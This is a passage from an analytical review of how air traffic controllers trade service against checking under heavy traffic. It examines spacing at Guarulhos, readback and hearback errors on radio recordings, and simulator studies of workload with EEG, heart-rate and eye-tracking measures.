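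The averages for the whole sample are less reassuring, with direct routes falling by roughly a third in busy periods and alerts rising many times over. Some of the rise in alerts would happen without any change in behaviour, because more aircraft produce more conflicts. Edwards thought traffic was unlikely to explain why alerts doubled between the two busy periods, because the average numbers of aircraft were similar, at 9.3 and 11.4. But if the aircraft fly unrelated paths, that difference means about 50% more pairs that could conflict, so traffic could explain perhaps half of the increase. Fatigue or less careful checking may explain the rest. Students with little training had few easier methods to fall back on, so they may have started cutting checks sooner than professionals would.

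### Controllers who leave too much room

Controllers might also respond to heavy traffic by adding margin. They would leave larger gaps between aircraft than the required minimum and put more aircraft into holding, even while the runway had room. Service would fall, as Sperandio expected, but by more than the traffic required.

Franciscone and Linhares suggest that controllers at Guarulhos, the busiest airport serving São Paulo, are too restrictive at peak times because they lack decision aids and established spacing techniques. In *"Congestionamentos fantasma" nos fluxos de tráfego aéreo* (2022), they compare arrivals there with phantom jams on motorways, where drivers who brake too hard cause a queue with no visible obstacle.

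A computer simulation used flight plans for 309 aircraft from 28 February 2019. With standard speeds and a minimum spacing of five nautical miles, the aircraft spent a total of 5 hours and 43 minutes in holding. With six to eight miles on final approach, the total rose to 33 hours, and the average rose from about 1 minute per aircraft to more than 6.

A small increase in spacing can have this effect because fewer aircraft can land. At 150 knots, an aircraft covers five miles in 2 minutes and seven miles in 2.8 minutes, so widening the gaps from five miles to seven cuts landings from 30 an hour to about 21. If 25 aircraft arrive every hour, the queue then grows by about four aircraft an hour.

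But Franciscone and Linhares chose the wider spacing themselves, to reproduce the restrictive behaviour they suspected. The simulation measures how much efficiency would be lost if controllers behaved this way, and provides no evidence that they do. The fuel results are even weaker, because the simulator estimated fuel use from flight time without considering speed. Aircraft in a run with high speeds therefore appeared to burn less fuel than in the standard run, despite holding for almost twice as long.

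They also surveyed 178 of the 260 controllers at the three units that handle Guarulhos arrivals, and 115 pilots. About 65% of controllers chose vectoring as the best way to sequence aircraft at busy times, and 75% said they relied on experience when they needed to widen a gap. More than 70% of pilots at least partly agreed that controllers managed speeds ineffectively. The reported answers don't show whether controllers leave more room than necessary at peaks. Only 12.9% of controllers named the lack of tools as the main cause of delay, although Franciscone and Linhares treat it as one of the main causes. The paper also reports the pilots' preference inconsistently, as speed control in the results and vectoring in the analysis.

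The best direct evidence is a log of the spacing that controllers and traffic managers agreed for three arrival streams on 42 days in 2018 and 2019. On 30 of those days, the spacing for the three streams was 20, 10 and 30 miles. Franciscone and Linhares infer that these values don't take account of wind or changes in demand. That is possible, but the log doesn't record wind or demand. The fixed spacing looks more like a standard method that saves people from working out a new spacing each day than like spacing that widens when traffic rises.

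The argument about behaviour at peaks relies on a study of another airport, Guangzhou in China. In *Empirical exploration of air traffic and human dynamics in terminal airspaces*, Yang and colleagues (2017) analysed three days of aircraft tracks and radio communications and divided the traffic into four phases, from free to congested. According to Franciscone and Linhares's summary, controllers in the second phase kept aircraft on standard routes and speeds, and their workload hardly rose despite more conflicts. This strongly supports Sperandio's account of controllers switching to a less demanding method. In the congested phase, controllers put safety ahead of efficiency, with wider separations and a lot of vectoring and holding.

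Controllers would also have to vector and hold aircraft when more arrive than the runway can take. To tell whether the cause is caution or lack of room, researchers could measure the gaps between aircraft as they land. If aircraft are holding while these gaps are wider than the wind, the aircraft types and the separation minimums require, controllers are wasting capacity. If the gaps are tight, the runway explains the delay.

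Over-restriction remains plausible, partly because the Maastricht controllers described defensive controlling without being asked about it. Wider gaps may also make up for less checking. When one aircraft is catching up with another at 20 knots, it uses up half a mile of spare room in 90 seconds and two miles in six minutes, so a controller who expects to be too busy to look again soon has good reason to leave two miles. Controllers who did this would be cutting both service and checks, but judged by spacing alone, they would look more careful than before. An observer would therefore have to record how often they check as well as how much room they leave.

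### Can the trade-off explain anything?

The obvious criticism of Hollnagel's principle is that it fits every outcome. A controller who misses a conflict was too thorough if he or she had spent the previous minute checking something else, and too efficient if not. If nobody missed anything, the balance was right. Hollnagel complains that people are expected "to be thorough, when with hindsight it was wrong to be efficient". His own principle can be applied with hindsight in the same way, particularly because he adds that making the trade-off is never wrong in itself.

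The best reply is that the general principle describes a constraint, since time spent planning can't also be spent acting. A household budget is also a constraint, and people don't reject the idea of a budget because it fails to predict what a family will buy. The principle is still useful because it gives investigators a reason to study ordinary shifts. Suppose they find that a controller skipped a certain check before 30% of incidents. That means little if controllers also skip it in 30% of busy periods when nothing goes wrong, and only a study of normal work can supply the second figure.

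This defence has a weakness, because researchers can't predict from a constraint alone whether controllers will cut service or checking first. The rules of thumb allow better predictions if researchers name the check and the expected change beforehand. "Normally OK" implies that controllers will more often skip a check that has rarely found anything. "Someone else will check" implies that they will check less when they believe a colleague is doing it too. Researchers could plant wrong readbacks in a simulator and tell half the controllers that a colleague was also listening for them. If both halves caught the same share under heavy traffic, "Someone else will check" would have failed for readbacks.

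Hollnagel holds that people make these trade-offs out of habit, so he could reply that one afternoon was too short to change the controllers' habits. That reply would be fair only if researchers had also measured those habits, for example by comparing controllers who normally work alone with those who normally have a colleague beside them.

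## Radio recordings: speech, message length and readback errors

Pilots make some wrong readbacks every day and facilities record the radio, so researchers can study these errors without planting them. Researchers at the FAA and at the Volpe Center, a US government transport research centre, have analysed more than 200 hours of these recordings. The recordings provide evidence on whether busy controllers speak faster, put more into each message and miss more wrong readbacks.

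### One voice at a time

A controller shares one frequency with all the pilots in the sector. If two people transmit at once, their signals may cancel each other out, or the stronger may drown out the weaker. Sharing a frequency therefore limits how much the controller and pilots can say in an hour, however quickly the controller thinks.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 45 aircraft use the frequency in an hour and each needs five exchanges of 9 seconds, where an exchange is one instruction and its readback. The exchanges take up almost 34 minutes, or 56% of the hour. If the controller combines instructions so that each aircraft needs only three exchanges of 12 seconds, the total falls to 27 minutes, or 45%. Combining instructions saves time because every exchange repeats certain parts, such as the call sign and the pause before the pilot answers. It also makes a pilot with an urgent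 report less likely to find the frequency busy.

Nine seconds is a realistic length for two transmissions and the silences after them. Prinzo and McClellan (2005), in *Terminal Radar Approach Control*, timed nearly 8,000 transmissions from the busiest periods at five of the busiest American approach facilities. Transmissions lasted 2.85 seconds on average, with an average silence of 1.74 seconds between them, so two transmissions, each followed by a silence, take about 9.2 seconds.

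Measures of radio time can therefore make a frequency look emptier than it is. In *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control*, Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues (2017) removed the silences from ten hours of en route recordings and found that the frequency was in use 35% of the time on average and 64% in the busiest hour. If the silences in that hour were as long as those on the approach tapes, almost no free time was left. The frequency was busiest during high-density or complex traffic, turbulence and detours around bad weather, which are also the times when pilots most need to make requests.

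Much of this talk is hard to cut. At Kansas City, 61% of the controllers' transmissions either told a pilot to change frequency or answered a pilot who had just arrived from another sector. In the invented hour, each aircraft needs one exchange of each kind, so a controller who has cut down to three exchanges per aircraft has only one left for everything else. The obvious way to save an exchange is to add a new height or heading to the reply when a pilot first calls.

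Text messages ease the limit. Before the system came into use at Kansas City, Lennertz and colleagues calculated that 46% of controllers' transmissions were frequency and altitude changes, which can be sent as text. The real saving depends on how many aircraft have the equipment.

### What a longer message costs

The Volpe researchers counted the pieces of information in each message and compared the pilot's readback with what the controller had said. *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) covered 47 hours of tape from eight centres, with 3,576 clearances and 27 readback errors. *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) covered 48 hours from eight approach facilities, with 9,409 substantive messages and 81 readback errors. Pilots read back fewer than 1% of clearances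 incorrectly in both studies, but longer messages accounted for a disproportionate share of the errors.

| Pieces of information | Wrong readbacks, approach | Error rate, approach | Error rate, en route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 12 | 0.5% | About 0.7% |
| 3 | 13 | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 14 | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| 5 or more | 26 | About 2.2% | About 4–5% |

The two columns of rates are not strictly comparable, because the approach study counted an instruction to fly a heading of 250 as two pieces of information and the en route study counted it as one. The rates also don't rise smoothly with message length. On approach, the rate was 3.6% for messages with five pieces and 0.7% for those with six, though the six-piece rate is based on only two errors.

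Long messages may also coincide with difficult moments, when the pilot has more to do, but experiments can separate the two. In a simulator study described by Cardosi and colleagues, Morrow and Rodvold (1993) gave pilots either one message with four commands or two messages with two commands each. Pilots made more errors and asked for clarification more often after the single long message. For *Misunderstandings in ATC Communication* (2013), Immanuel Barshi and Candace Farris tested message length, speech rate, English proficiency and mental workload in the laboratory. They found that readback errors increased with the number of topics in a message. Their participants were undergraduates, who lack a pilot's knowledge of what a controller is likely to say next.

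Cardosi and colleagues report that message length mattered less in recordings of ground control, and less still in those of controllers handling take-offs and landings. They suggest that pilots near an airport often know what instruction is coming, so they have less to remember. But if the controller gives a different instruction, the pilot may read back the one they expected.

The approach rates give a rough estimate of how many errors combining messages would add in the invented hour. If each aircraft needs ten pieces of information, five messages with two pieces each would produce about 1.1 wrong readbacks an hour among the 45 aircraft. Three messages, two with three pieces and one with four, would produce about 1.5. If the controller misses 40% of the wrong readbacks, as on the approach tapes, combining messages would add one uncaught error about every seven hours and save nearly seven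 minutes of radio time each hour.

A controller would probably never notice so small a difference, but would notice the free radio time at once. The estimate also assumes that the controller checks long and short readbacks equally well, which may not be true. In one of Cardosi's en route examples, a controller gave a pilot a height, an altimeter pressure setting and a speed of 200 knots. The pilot read back the wrong pressure setting and a speed of 300 knots. The controller corrected the pressure setting, which was the last thing the pilot had said, and missed the speed.

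### Which wrong readbacks controllers miss

A hearback error is a controller's failure to correct a wrong readback. Controllers missed 32 of the 81 wrong readbacks (40%) on the approach tapes, but only 3 of 27 (11%) on the en route tapes. At Kansas City they missed 2 of 9. Morrow, Lee and Rodvold (1993) studied 42 hours of recordings from four approach facilities and found that controllers corrected only about half of the wrong readbacks.

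Approach controllers work with aircraft that are closer together and changing course more often, so the higher rate may look like the effect of a heavier load. But the kinds of error also differed:

| Wrong item on the approach tapes | Wrong readbacks | Missed by the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | 29 | 16 (55%) |
| Radio frequency | 21 | 5 (24%) |
| Height | 14 | 3 (21%) |
| Speed | 10 | 5 (50%) |
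| Other | 7 | 3 (43%) |

Heading errors were the most common type on approach, and controllers missed more than half of them. Only one of the 27 en route errors involved a heading. Excluding headings, approach controllers missed 16 of 52 errors, or 31%. The mix of errors therefore explains part of the gap between approach and en route control, and workload, habit or chance may explain the rest.

Controllers were best at catching wrong heights, which fits Sperandio's view that they protect what matters most for safety. Two aircraft at the same height can collide, whereas a wrong heading often shows up on radar within a minute or so. Cardosi and colleagues suggest instead that controllers assign the same few heights and frequencies all day, so a wrong one stands out. I think this explanation is at least as likely, because controllers were almost as good at catching wrong radio frequencies,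 which are rarely as urgent.

Controllers still miss some serious errors. One en route controller told a pilot to descend to 12,000 feet, and the pilot read back 2,000. In the next transmission, the controller gave the local altimeter setting and didn't mention the mistake.

A controller may notice an error but let it pass because radar shows the aircraft doing the right thing. Pilots and controllers used different call signs 79 times on the approach tapes, and about half of these mismatches went uncorrected without causing a problem. In seven other cases the wrong aircraft answered a clearance, which is potentially much more dangerous, and the controllers caught all seven. This suggests that controllers sort mistakes by importance, although a reply from the wrong aircraft may also be easier to notice.

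Counts of wrong readbacks also miss some lost checks, because a controller can catch an error only if the pilot reads the instruction back. On the 1996 approach tapes, pilots read back 60% of messages in full and 26% in part, and answered most of the others with a bare acknowledgement or an indirect reply. Cardosi and colleagues note that pilots often replace a readback with "roger" when the frequency is congested. On a busy day, the count of wrong readbacks could therefore fall because pilots are repeating less, and the controller's record would look better even though the controller had fewer chances to catch errors.

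### Faster, shorter or fuller messages

A controller who is short of radio time can speak faster, use fewer words for each instruction, or give more instructions in one message. Controllers at Orly and Frankfurt used fewer words, but a controller can do that and also give more instructions in one message.

Lennertz and colleagues write that controllers may speak faster when a frequency is nearly full, which makes their speech harder to understand. They give this as background and didn't measure speech rate. The two earlier Volpe studies noted fast speech only when it accompanied a communication problem, so their results can't show whether speed causes errors or whether it rises with traffic. Cardosi found one such case among 27 errors, and the approach study found none.

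Prinzo and McClellan's transmission counts provide some indirect evidence. In one hour of New York approach recordings, pilots and controllers made 1,355 transmissions, or one every 2.7 seconds including silences. Across all the facilities, the average transmission lasted 2.85 seconds excluding silences, so transmissions in the New York sample must have been shorter than average. An hour of Southern California approach recordings had 631 transmissions, or one every 5.7 seconds.

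People on the crowded New York frequency evidently said less in each transmission, spoke faster, or both, and about half of the transmissions came from pilots rather than controllers. The comparison is between two places, so it can't show that anyone's speech changed as traffic rose. New York has its own routes, procedures and local habits, and its controllers might be just as brief on a quiet morning.

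Speaking faster saves less time than it seems to if pilots then need repeats. Guidance on speaking slowly cites a comparison in which 5% of instructions led to a wrong readback or a request for a repeat at 156 words a minute, and 12% did at 210. If 100 instructions last 5 seconds each at the slower rate, speaking at the faster rate saves 129 seconds. But seven more of them go wrong, and if each extra exchange takes 9 seconds, that uses up 63 seconds, about half the saving. Barshi and Farris's experiments suggest that speed may not be decisive on its own, so the time lost to repeats could be lower, at least for listeners who aren't also flying an aeroplane.

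Judith Bürki-Cohen, who analysed over 48 hours of ground-control recordings from twelve towers for *An Analysis of Tower (Ground) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (1995), advises controllers to speak slowly, especially when they are under pressure and have no time to repeat themselves. This is hard to do under pressure because speaking fast saves time immediately, while any problems it causes appear a few seconds later.

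Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2006), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance*, write that controllers sometimes send longer, more complex messages so that they can make fewer calls. They analysed 50 hours of recordings from five approach facilities, all from periods that the facilities considered busy. Pilots made more errors and asked for more repeats when messages were more complex, and the effect was strongest for arriving aircraft. With no quiet periods for comparison, the recordings can't show that controllers used longer messages because they were busy.

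Comparing these busy hours with the 1996 study's hours, half of them busy and half moderate, is of limited use because the two studies are nearly ten years apart, cover partly different facilities and count complexity differently. Pilots had also changed their habits, giving full readbacks to more than 82% of messages in the later study, up from 60% in the earlier one.

### Telling busy periods from busy places

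The claim that controllers miss more wrong readbacks under load rests mostly on an argument about attention. Cardosi and colleagues point out that the controller may already be thinking about the next message while the pilot is reading back the last one, particularly when workload is high. This is plausible, and Morrow, Lee and Rodvold found that communication problems were associated with traffic level as well as message length. But they counted partial readbacks as problems, so part of the link may reflect pilots saying less rather than controllers listening less well.

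The 1996 approach study was designed well for testing the argument. Half of its hours came from periods of high workload and half from periods of moderate workload, with arrivals and departures equally represented in each. But the researchers pooled the results and did not report the error rate or the share of errors missed for each half.

Separating the halves would have been only a partial test, because there were so few errors. Suppose controllers miss 30% of wrong readbacks in moderate periods and 50% in busy ones. If the 81 errors split evenly, we would expect them to miss about 12 of 40 in one half and 20 of 40 in the other. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in about one in fifteen such studies. An 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 180 errors, which means more than 100 hours of tape.

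More hours of recordings wouldn't remove the other differences between busy and quiet periods. Each facility decided what counted as high workload, so a moderate hour in New York might be a busy one in Phoenix. Busy hours come at particular times of day, when different airlines may be flying and the controller may be nearer the end of a shift. Bad weather adds traffic to a frequency and makes instructions longer because pilots need new routes. It also gives pilots, who make the readback errors, more to do.

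Hurst and Rose came closer to studying load itself. In 1978 they published 3,110 observations from 13 American radar rooms, comparing traffic and radio time with how controllers behaved. That many observations can cover a wide range of traffic, which the studies of readback errors don't. But radio time is a total, so it doesn't distinguish one long clearance from four short ones.

Researchers could test this better by following the same controllers on the same sector through quiet and busy hours. For each message, they would record the number of instructions, the words per minute, the number of aircraft on the frequency, and whether the controller corrected any mistake. They would compare hours with similar weather and the same mix of arrivals and departures. Automatic transcription could make it practical to process hundreds of hours of recordings, but software is likely to do worst on clipped,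 overlapping and very fast speech. If such speech is more common in busy periods, transcription mistakes could be mistaken for pilots' errors more often as traffic rises, so people would still need to listen to every apparent wrong readback.

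## Simulator and laboratory experiments with rising traffic

Radio recordings can't show what a controller would have done in the same sector with twice the traffic. In a simulator, researchers can give the same controller the same airspace with light, moderate and heavy traffic, in random order, so busy periods don't coincide with bad weather or the end of a shift. They can also send in more aircraft than a real facility would accept.

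Most experimenters have recorded controllers' reported workload or their heart and brain activity, and few have recorded how the controllers worked. This makes the results hard to interpret when measured workload stops rising with traffic. The controllers may have switched to an easier method, but the ratings may also have reached the top of the scale, the sample may have been too small to show a further rise, or the extra traffic may not have made the task harder.

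### Sixteen controllers and two runways

In 1971, Coeterier asked 16 approach controllers at Amsterdam to put arriving aircraft into a landing order. As Mogford and colleagues describe the experiment, each of two simulated runways had four, five, six or seven arrivals. One runway had little room for manoeuvre because three military airfields lay nearby. The aircraft on the controllers' displays did not move.

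Controllers' strategies were more alike for the cramped runway at every traffic level. For both runways, their strategies and the information they requested became more alike as the number of arrivals grew. Coeterier thought this was because controllers can improvise when they have few aircraft and plenty of space, but dense traffic or tight airspace leaves few workable solutions and makes them plan earlier. Some personality traits also affected the choice of strategy.

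Coeterier studied controllers' methods directly, which few later experimenters did, and his range of four to seven aircraft falls between the traffic levels at which the Orly controllers used direct and standard routes. His controllers' choices of landing order converged as traffic rose, although the number of possible orders grew from 24 with four aircraft to 5,040 with seven. Most of those orders would be absurd, such as landing the farthest aircraft first, and Coeterier thought that the sensible ones became scarcer. This is the rival explanation that heavy traffic leaves no room for individual treatment, and it doesn't depend on workload.

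The static display supports the rival explanation, because controllers had less reason to save time when the traffic wasn't moving. Workload could still explain the result, since seven aircraft are harder to keep in mind than four even in a still picture.

### Ratings and activity that rise with traffic

Stein (1985), also summarised by Mogford and colleagues, had ten controllers work a series of one-hour simulations with low, moderate or high task load, set by varying the number of aircraft and how tightly they clustered. The controllers rated their workload every minute on the ten-point ATWIT scale, and giving these ratings did not noticeably harm their performance. Four variables predicted the ratings best: clustering, the number of aircraft handed to other sectors, the total number of flights, and the number of aircraft received from other sectors. Together they had a correlation of 0.85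 with the ratings, accounting for about 72% of the variance.

This is probably weaker evidence against regulation than it looks, even beside the 40% that Sanderson and colleagues could explain at best. Stein's scenarios covered a wider range of workload than theirs, and his statistical procedure picked the variables that best fitted these ten people. Those variables would probably predict another ten people's ratings less well.

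Stein didn't record methods, so controllers could have changed theirs despite the correlation between their ratings and traffic. If a controller's rating rose from 2 to 5, fell to 4 after the controller switched to standard routes, and then rose to 8, it would still correlate strongly with traffic. Controllers may also have caused some of the clustering that predicted the ratings so well, since putting scattered arrivals into a line brings them closer together.

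Counting instructions could also mislead, because Krol's controllers rated watching an aircraft as more demanding than controlling it, so a busy controller might give extra instructions to save mental effort. Krol assumed that controlling is less demanding because an aircraft is easier to predict just after an instruction, but did not test this separately.

In the simulations by Davis and colleagues, time spent on manual tasks and on the radio rose with traffic, up to a load close to saturation. But a second airport in the sector did not affect how busy the controllers were.

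Buckley and colleagues (1983) tested 31 controllers on two sector layouts with three levels of traffic, from very light to very heavy. Both traffic and layout affected almost all of their ten performance measures, and the effect of traffic depended on the layout. In a further experiment, 39 controllers each worked the same hour of traffic twelve times, and the researchers used the results to sort their measures into four groups: conflicts, time and distance under control, communication, and delay. These groups separate safety from service, which is necessary for testing Sperandio's prediction, but Buckley and colleagues were studying whether simulators gave dependable measurements and did not examine whether delays grew before conflicts did.

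Arad and colleagues, who developed a formula for controllers' load in the early 1960s, limited their work to the amounts of traffic that were practical for each sector. They thought that very heavy traffic created additional and very complex kinds of load that their formula didn't cover. But the feedback theory makes its most distinctive prediction about traffic beyond those limits, where controllers should run out of methods that take less effort.

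### Arrivals at up to 55 an hour

German researchers simulated traffic above the normal limit. In *Indexing Mental Workload During Simulated Air Traffic Control Tasks* (2020), Radüntz, Fürstenau and colleagues had 21 people guide arriving aircraft to a runway in a simulator in Braunschweig, at 25, 35, 45 or 55 aircraft an hour. Sixteen were approach or tower controllers, and five worked for the German Aerospace Center, which runs the simulator.

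Each participant worked eight scenarios of 20 to 25 minutes over two days, in random order. Each traffic level appeared twice, once with ordinary traffic and once with a priority flight, whose pilot reported a sick passenger after about 11 minutes and asked to land early. The researchers call 55 arrivals an hour highly improbable for a single runway. At 150 knots and with three miles between aircraft, one lands every 72 seconds, or 50 an hour, so at 55 an hour aircraft arrive faster than they can land.

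Participants rated their workload on a five-point scale every five minutes, and the researchers recorded their brain activity with electrodes. Software classified each second of the recording as low, moderate or high workload, using a rhythm at the front of the head that tends to strengthen with mental effort and one farther back that tends to weaken. The researchers had trained the software on 54 people doing laboratory tasks and didn't retrain it for air traffic control. They converted the results into an index from 0 (every reading low) to 100 (every reading high), then compared the two and a half minutes after the priority request with the same minutes in the ordinary runs.

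Across all 21 people, the index rose with traffic, and every pair of levels differed significantly except 35 and 45 an hour. The researchers then divided the participants by how much their workload ratings had changed with traffic. Among the 12 whose ratings had changed more, the index rose with traffic up to 45 an hour but was not significantly higher at 55 than at 45. Among the other nine, it did not differ significantly between any of the levels.

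The levelling-off above 45 an hour appears only in a group of 12 controllers. Radüntz and colleagues suggest that they changed their strategy, as their training prepares them to do, but this is an inference from the brain recordings.

The index had probably not reached its ceiling, because it rose further when the priority request came at 55 an hour. The small sample is a more serious problem, because a non-significant difference among 12 people doesn't show that their workload was the same at both levels. In the full group of 21, the index was significantly higher at 55 than at 45. The measurement also came early in the run. If aircraft arrived evenly from the start, about eight had appeared by the eleventh minute at 45 an hour and about ten at 55. The effect of two more aircraft could easily be too small to detect in 12 people.

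### The route of one aircraft

The researchers also recorded how far the sick passenger's aircraft flew between its first call and landing, and how far the same aircraft flew in the ordinary run, to check that participants gave it priority. These distances, which the table gives in nautical miles, bear more directly on method. The spread is the difference between the longest and shortest routes that participants gave the aircraft in the ordinary run.

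| Arrivals an hour | Median route, ordinary run | Spread among the 12 whose ratings changed more | Spread among the other nine | Median route with priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40.4 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 39.1 |
| 35 | 44.2 | 9.9 | 7.2 | 39.6 |
| 45 | 48.3 | 7.0 | 2.1 | 39.6 |
| 55 | 47.9 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 40.2 |

In the ordinary runs, the median route grew by about eight miles between 25 and 45 arrivals an hour, then levelled off. Participants also chose more similar routes as traffic rose, like those in Coeterier's study. Their routes for this aircraft differed by up to ten miles at 35 arrivals an hour, but by less than two at 55. This fits Sperandio's account of controllers moving from individual routes to a standard one.

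By 45 aircraft an hour, the nine people whose ratings changed less had almost converged on a common route, while the routes of the other 12 still differed by seven miles. The nine may have kept their workload steadier by converging sooner. This is only a possibility, because the comparison covers one aircraft per run, and a spread depends on the two most extreme people and tends to be a little smaller in a smaller group. Radüntz and colleagues also found no personal characteristic that distinguished the two groups.

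Lack of room doesn't fully explain the longer routes. When the pilot asked for priority at 55 aircraft an hour, the median route was almost eight miles shorter than in the ordinary run, so a shorter route was available to at least that aircraft. The others presumably had to make way for it, so controllers could not have given every aircraft a route that short.

The priority request also tested how much capacity participants had left. At 55 aircraft an hour, the nine gave the priority aircraft routes that differed by only four miles. The routes given by the 12 differed by 17 miles, so at least one of them almost certainly brought the sick passenger in by a much longer route. The 12 also tended to have more losses of separation at this traffic level, but there were too few losses in the whole experiment to analyse.

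These scenarios come close to the stricter test of the feedback theory, because the priority request added work while traffic stayed the same. Researchers could complete the test by comparing the other aircraft's routes with and without the request, but the published comparison covers only the priority aircraft.

### Hearts, timing and a drop at the top

A measure can also look flat because it was taken at the wrong time. Radüntz, Mühlhausen and colleagues (2020), in *Cardiovascular Biomarkers' Inherent Timescales in Mental Workload Assessment*, analysed the heartbeats of the same 21 people. In the three minutes after the priority request, heart rate was higher at 45 and 55 arrivals an hour than at 25, and higher with the request than without. By minutes 17 to 20, neither difference was reliable. However, one measure of variation in the time between heartbeats distinguished heavy traffic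 from light only in the later period. The brain index covered only the earlier minutes, so the levelling-off might have disappeared later in the run as the queue for the runway grew.

Heart rate also fell at the highest traffic level, 55 an hour, in one group, the nine participants with less than 11 years' experience. (These are not the same nine whose ratings changed less.) Their heart rate fell in the ordinary run but rose in the run with the priority request. The researchers suggest that these participants had reached their limit and were mentally exhausted, and that the request forced them to cope without giving up.

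Switching to an easier method would produce the same drop, and so would no longer trying to control everything, as the busiest participants in Büsing and Hansman's merging game seemed to do. Researchers can't tell from heart rate whether a controller has found an easier method or stopped trying without knowing whether the controller was still making the necessary checks. The drop may also have occurred because participants felt more relaxed among colleagues, since most of the nine worked for the centre that ran the simulator.

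In *Power law model for subjective mental workload*, Fürstenau and Radüntz (2021) found that when these arrival simulations included an unusual event, workload ratings became significantly more sensitive to traffic above a critical level. Heavy traffic may feel manageable only as long as every flight is routine. Fürstenau and Radüntz described the ratings with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and flattens at both ends. Ratings on a five-point scale have to level off somewhere, so a good fit to this curve can't show whether controllers were regulating their workload or had run out of higher numbers to choose.

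### When the controller changes the traffic

Controllers can also lower their later workload by acting on the traffic now, as Loft and colleagues proposed. Spanish researchers built this into COMETA, a model that predicts workload from traffic and was developed at CRIDA, an air traffic research centre in Madrid. In the version that Ibáñez-Gijón, Travieso and colleagues (2023) tested in *Experimental validation of COMETA model of mental workload in air traffic control*, the score for a sector is the sum of the scores of its aircraft:

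Score of one aircraft = 1 + *F* + 4*C* + 2*V* + 2*N* − *R*

*F* depends on how busy the crossings on its route are, and *C* is 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 for a conflict, depending on its severity. *V* is 0.1 if the aircraft is climbing or descending, and *N* is 0.15 if it is off the standard routes. *R* is 0.5 for an aircraft with none of these complications and 0 for all others.

An aircraft cruising on a standard route with no crossings therefore scores 0.5. One climbing off the standard routes scores 1.5, and a conflict of the most serious kind raises the score to 2.7. If the controller stops the climb safely below the other aircraft, the score drops to 1.3, because only the non-standard route still counts.

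The original model used only planned traffic. This version recalculates the predicted workload every second from what the aircraft are actually doing, so the controller's instructions affect it. But two controllers who produce the same radar tracks get the same predicted workload, even if one compares every pair of aircraft and the other treats them as a stream. Ibáñez-Gijón and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out changes of strategy.

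They tested it on 24 students, who had an hour's training and then worked six 16-minute scenarios. Each scenario had 6 or 12 aircraft in the sector at a time, in airspace of low, medium or high complexity. The simplest airspace had only three standard routes, and the most complex had six standard routes and two non-standard ones. Students rated their workload from 1 to 7 every two minutes.

The ratings rose with both traffic and complexity, and they correlated with the model's score at 0.50. But the part of the score that covers crossings between standard routes, which the scenario largely fixed, correlated with the ratings at 0.48 by itself. So letting the students' actions change the score seems to have added little in this experiment, though it might matter more in scenarios with more conflicts.

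### A plateau without regulation

With 12 aircraft, the model's score did not rise significantly between medium and high complexity. The extra routes made the airspace more complicated but also spread the aircraft farther apart. These effects roughly cancelled out, so task demand, as the model measures it, stopped rising. An experimenter who labelled these scenarios "medium" and "high" and then found equal workload could easily have concluded, wrongly, that controllers were regulating their workload.

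The number of mouse clicks also levelled off between medium and high complexity, while the ratings, according to the researchers, rose in a straight line. The students' heart rates and skin responses stayed flat across all six scenarios, but the researchers blame this largely on the wristbands, which lost much of the data.

They ran each scenario once with nobody controlling it, counted the conflicts, and subtracted those that remained when a student was in charge. This method would help in other experiments because it shows how much work the traffic created and how much of it the student removed. In the simplest airspace, the students had no conflicts to remove. In the more complex airspace, they removed more conflicts with 12 aircraft than with 6, partly because there were more to remove.

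Muñoz-de-Escalona and colleagues predicted that controllers under load would use more height changes relative to heading and speed changes. The students' instructions also partly test this prediction. In the most complex airspace, students gave more height instructions with 12 aircraft than with 6, while the number of speed instructions did not change significantly in any condition. This fits the prediction, but the students could not change headings in these scenarios. They may also have used height more because there were more conflicts to solve, and height is the quickest way to solve one.

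The evidence on service is mixed. Each flight plan gave a height and speed at which the aircraft should leave the sector. In the simplest airspace, students got a smaller share of aircraft to the planned height with 12 aircraft than with 6, as Sperandio's theory predicts. In the most complex airspace, they got a larger share to the planned height with 12.

The students also had few services they could stop providing. A researcher playing the pilot answered every instruction with "received" and never asked for a shortcut. Professional controllers can save a good deal of effort by refusing requests, so an experiment without requests may exaggerate how soon people run out of easy ways to save effort.

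### Where students looked

Much recent simulator research aims to detect workload automatically. *Rapid Mental Workload Detection of Air Traffic Controllers with Three EEG Sensors* describes an experiment that varied the density of simulated traffic to produce different levels of workload. The researchers recruited 41 licensed Chinese controllers because most participants in earlier experiments had been students. Such a detector might warn a supervisor that a controller is under strain, but it can't identify which checks the controller has stopped making.

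Eye tracking can detect higher workload to some extent. *Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors in conflict detection* (Navia, Ibáñez-Gijón and colleagues, 2025) used the scenarios from the COMETA experiment with 24 students with no air traffic control experience. With 12 aircraft instead of 6, the students reported more workload, blinked less, and had pupils about 1% wider.

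The students also spent less time looking at the flight-plan sheet, and because there were twice as many aircraft, the time per aircraft fell by more than half. The researchers interpret this as a shift towards avoiding conflicts and away from correcting details before handing aircraft on, which would mean giving up a secondary objective. The change can't have saved the students much effort, though, because the sheet took up only 4% of their viewing time, or less than 40 seconds of a 16-minute run.

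The time the students spent looking at the sector itself did not change significantly with traffic. They already spent 83% of their viewing time on it, so they could add little more, and each aircraft got roughly half as much attention when there were 12 as when there were six. This resembles the first response to overload on Hollnagel's list, looking at everything less closely, and it affects the checks that keep aircraft apart as well as the service. But with only six aircraft, the students may have looked at the sector for longer than they needed to, so some of the lost viewing time may not have mattered.

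Navia and colleagues write that blinking and pupil size accounted for up to 94% of the variance in workload. The figure seems to come from a correlation of −0.94 between blinking and workload ratings, which would correspond to about 88% of the variance. The correlation is based on the averages of six scenarios, which smooth out differences between people, so it is weak evidence of how well an eye tracker could measure one controller's workload at a given moment.

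### Two conflicts, noticed or not

Navia and colleagues looked more closely at two conflicts they had placed at the start of the busiest scenario. In the easier one, two aircraft would lose separation after 140 seconds unless the student acted. Only 8 of the 24 students prevented it. They looked at the two aircraft for an average of 36 seconds, compared with 16 seconds for those who failed. Six of the eight changed the height of the climbing aircraft, and none of the 16 who failed did.

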